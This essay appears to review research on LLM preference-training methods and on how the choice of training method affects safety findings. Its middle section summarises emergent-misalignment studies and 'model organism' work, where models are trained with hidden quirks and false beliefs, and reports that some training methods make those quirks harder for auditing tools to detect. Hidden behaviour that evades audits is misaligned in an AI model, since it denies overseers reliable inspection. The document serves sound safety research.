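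Li's data don't establish the conclusion that the choice of loss function makes a difference of only about one percentage point. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, and even ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. Li also used each method's published default settings, and some methods might have done better with tuning.

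A software bug weakens the statistics further, because changing the seed did not change the order of the training data. Twelve of the 20 methods finished with the same loss under all five seeds, so their five runs may contain little more information than one. Li fixed the bug and retrained SFT and four preference methods. The results confirmed the main ranking, but Li did not retrain all 20 methods.

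The ranking at 1.5 billion parameters nearly reversed at 7 billion:

| Training method | GSM8K score, 1.5B model | GSM8K score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

A group that could train only the smaller model would have discarded SimPO, which did best on the larger one. However, the larger model was trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Li attributes the reversal to model size because LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but nobody tested full fine-tuning at 7 billion.

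Much of the difference at 7 billion parameters came from formatting. The scores in the table count only answers in the expected format. Under more lenient marking, SimPO's score would be 4.9 points lower and SFT's 3.9 points higher, which shrinks the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The choice of method also mattered much less on harder problems. On the competition problems in MATH, five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within 0.54 points of one another.

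The study covers only one model family and mostly one kind of problem. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that used different tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful, harmless answers. It tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, trying three values of each of three settings for every algorithm.

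The top group included IPO, DPO, GRPO, an older algorithm called REINFORCE and a form of rejection sampling, but not PPO. Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, however, so their result doesn't show that ordinary DPO does equally well. The AI judge that compared the models' responses was also only about 70% accurate. Most of the authors work at Google, but the experiments aren't evidence of how Google trains Gemini.

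Together, the two studies suggest that researchers have put more effort into inventing new losses than the results justify. But beliefs about labs may not have caused that effort. Li compares the DPO variants to those of generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier type of image generator. Researchers published hundreds of papers claiming to improve on the original GAN, but a 2018 comparison found that most variants did no better under controlled conditions. That was years before outsiders had any chatbot training methods to imitate.

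### Three treatments of one number

GRPO has acquired variants too. Two popular ones are Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") and DAPO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed that all three methods differ in how they treat the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. If k of G responses are correct and each earns a reward of 1 or 0, the standard deviation is:

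σ = √( k(G − k) ) / G

The standard deviation of a group's rewards, σ, is zero when all the responses are right or all are wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half are right. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group's average reward, so the size of its update is proportional to σ². GRPO also divides by σ, so its update is proportional to σ. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups where σ is zero and samples others to replace them.

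If the model gets one answer right out of eight, σ is about 0.33. GRPO then gives the problem about 66% of the weight of an evenly split one, while Dr. GRPO gives it about 44%. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight than Dr. GRPO to problems that the model almost never or almost always solves.

Bay and Yearick checked the formula in a simulation with 6,000 problems. Over 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter rose to 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Learning was fastest with DAPO, but it required oversampling by a factor of 3.5. Bay and Yearick also used a Llama model's success rates on 215,608 real maths problems to estimate that, with eight responses per problem, 44% of groups contain no useful comparison.

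These results are narrow. The simulation used one adjustable number per problem instead of a language model, and the analysis leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and any reward other than right or wrong. Dr. GRPO and DAPO also make other changes, including to how response length affects training. The methods aren't interchangeable, but a researcher can now predict one important difference between them without running new experiments.

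### Cost, software, data and speed

Practical constraints are enough to explain many of outside researchers' choices, whatever they believe about labs. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) used a model with only 350 million parameters, trained on Colab, Google's online notebook service. The researchers needed LoRA to fit DPO into memory, and they ran it for one pass through the data, though they would have preferred two. Online reinforcement learning would have been harder still. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, it took about six times as long as SFT.

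Software makes some methods much easier to use than others. *AlignTune* (Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) provides a single interface for SFT and RLHF-style training, built on the TRL and Unsloth libraries. TRL includes a GRPO trainer, which Fetanat (2026) used in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and code.

Public datasets favour DPO in particular. *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) explains that DPO users want to reuse existing preference data because generating responses and collecting human judgements is expensive.

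New losses are also quick to write up. Adding an algorithm to Li's framework requires only a new loss function. Researchers have reasons to hurry, since Du and colleagues found that the typical AI topic loses half its prominence within a month of its peak. Papers that combined topics in unusual ways also received about twice as many upvotes as conventional ones.

A university group can work within all these limits, which is partly why Ng praised DPO in *AI Discovers New Antibiotics, OpenAI Revamps Safety, Researchers Define AGI*. But it is hard to tell whether researchers choose a method because it is convenient or because a lab used it. A library's maintainers might add an algorithm because a lab used it. Students who then chose it because it was in the library would truthfully say they chose it for convenience, even though the lab's choice had influenced them indirectly.

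### When safety findings depend on the training method

Mistaken beliefs about labs are most harmful when safety researchers use a small model as a stand-in for a deployed one. If researchers think labs mainly use DPO, a small model tuned with DPO looks to them like a miniature commercial assistant. The mode-collapse post attributed a deployed model's behaviour to training the model had not received, which is a related mistake.

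The training method can change safety results even when the base model is the same. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that start behaving badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the runs it compares, the general bad behavior appeared after far fewer steps with SFT than with reinforcement learning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an average misalignment rate of 33.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after three rounds of SFT, compared with 42.2% for a distillation method called OPD.

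Some papers nevertheless make broad claims from narrow tests. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tests whether safety training occupies a separable part of a model's weights. The researchers repeated their analysis on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with DPO, got the same results, and called the pattern "robust to the choice of alignment method". Testing one more method on one small model is a useful check, but it can't support a claim about alignment methods in general.

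*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) says its theory explains why "all existing alignment methods" share similar weaknesses. According to the theory, these weaknesses come from the way models generate text one token at a time, which most of these methods have in common. But "all existing" includes methods that companies have never disclosed, which outsiders can't test.

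*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how much the training method matters. A "model organism" is a model that researchers train to have an odd or harmful behaviour so they can test whether auditing tools detect it. They usually make one by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of the behaviour. The tools often detect behaviours added this way, but a behaviour that arose during a lab's normal training might be harder to find.

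The team trained 61 models with about 1 billion parameters each, using three harmless quirks: preferring Italian food, mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters, and holding a set of false beliefs about baking cakes. Six of the seven training methods added the quirk after ordinary post-training, using DPO or one of two kinds of SFT, with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh added it during post-training, by repeating the public DPO stage of AI2's OLMo 2 with part of the data changed.

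A model that mentions submarines more often would be easier to detect, so the team adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then applied four tools that examine or alter a model's internal activations. One of these, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The results varied greatly with the training method. Models that learned a quirk during the ordinary DPO stage were often harder to interpret than models given the quirk afterwards. Models that learned it by imitating another model with the quirk were usually much harder still. Otherwise, no method consistently made models easier or harder to interpret across quirks, tools and base models.

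This is strong evidence that success on a typical model organism may not carry over to a model trained differently. It doesn't show how well the tools would work on a commercial model, which is far larger and has probably been through reinforcement learning that this experiment didn't include.

Some findings carry over between settings, at least in part. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy tested Anthropic's finding that a model generalises better when its training examples include the reasons for a behaviour. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box. With examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each training response began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

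But adding an irrelevant sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A result can therefore reappear in a smaller model without having the same cause. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy found that later SFT on harmless data could erase behaviour taught by alignment training, even though the model kept its other abilities. Anyone who studies a model after only one stage of training could miss an effect like this from the next stage.

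### Research that doesn't copy the labs

Outside researchers can do valuable work without using the same methods as labs. Rafailov and colleagues developed DPO at a university when the best-known lab method was InstructGPT's PPO recipe. Meta later used DPO for Llama 3.

Academic work on DPO can be valuable even if frontier labs use something else, because a method can be useful to small teams, or help researchers understand how preference training works, without ever appearing in a commercial model. Du and colleagues found that the variety of topics in their sample stayed roughly constant over nearly three years, so the rise of GRPO doesn't seem to have crowded out the rest of AI research.

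The reply doesn't justify using a small DPO model as evidence about Claude or GPT. Labs can test a newly proposed method on their own models before adopting it, as Meta did when it compared DPO with PPO. But a claim about a deployed model's safety needs evidence that the result holds for that model, and a lab's later interest in the method isn't such evidence.

### Practices that limit the harm

Researchers could grade their claims about labs by the quality of the evidence and word them accordingly:

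- If a developer has named the method for the model in question, they can state it as fact: "Meta used DPO for Llama 3.1 405B."
- If the developer named it only for an older model, they should include the model and date: "OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT in 2022."
- If the developer has named only a general approach, they should not add an algorithm: "OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning."
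- If the claim comes from outsiders, they should attribute it: "Some researchers guessed that o1 used tree search."

This would make phrases like "the method used by leading labs" rare, because few papers could support them. It would also help reviewers spot weak justifications for experiments.

With fully documented models, researchers don't have to guess about the training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's behaviour after post-training. The researchers gave four versions of a model the same post-training, using Olmo 3's SFT data (2.15 million conversations) and its DPO method with 270,000 preference pairs. Models trained on more positive text about AI remained better aligned. Readers can see exactly which kinds of post-training the effect persisted through.

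Intermediate versions of a model are also useful because they show at which stage a behaviour appears. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that few open-weight models come with a version from each stage of post-training, and calls OLMo a notable exception. Repeating an experiment on another model family would help show that a result doesn't depend on how AI2 trains OLMo.

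Researchers can also vary the training method as a check. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares the internal effects of PPO, DPO, GRPO and three other methods on three model families. It concludes that any claim about a method's internal effects should be limited to the base architecture and layer studied. De la Fuente and Conmy similarly write that their claims concern SFT, "not post-training as a whole".

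Safety researchers should also check what else their training has done to a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes organisms that show the intended behaviour equally often but differ greatly in how well they can hold a conversation. One had learned to answer a question about buying a car with a single "yes" or "no". When asked to explain its decision, it gave no reasons, which made it harder to audit. An auditing method could fail on such a model because training damaged its ability to converse, rather than because the behaviour is well hidden.

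Finally, researchers need to check their measurements. Li recommends testing methods at the size at which people will use them and confirming that different seeds produce different runs. Fetanat audited the program that graded his models' code and found four faults, all of which could only make wrong answers look right. He withheld the affected results for the trained models.
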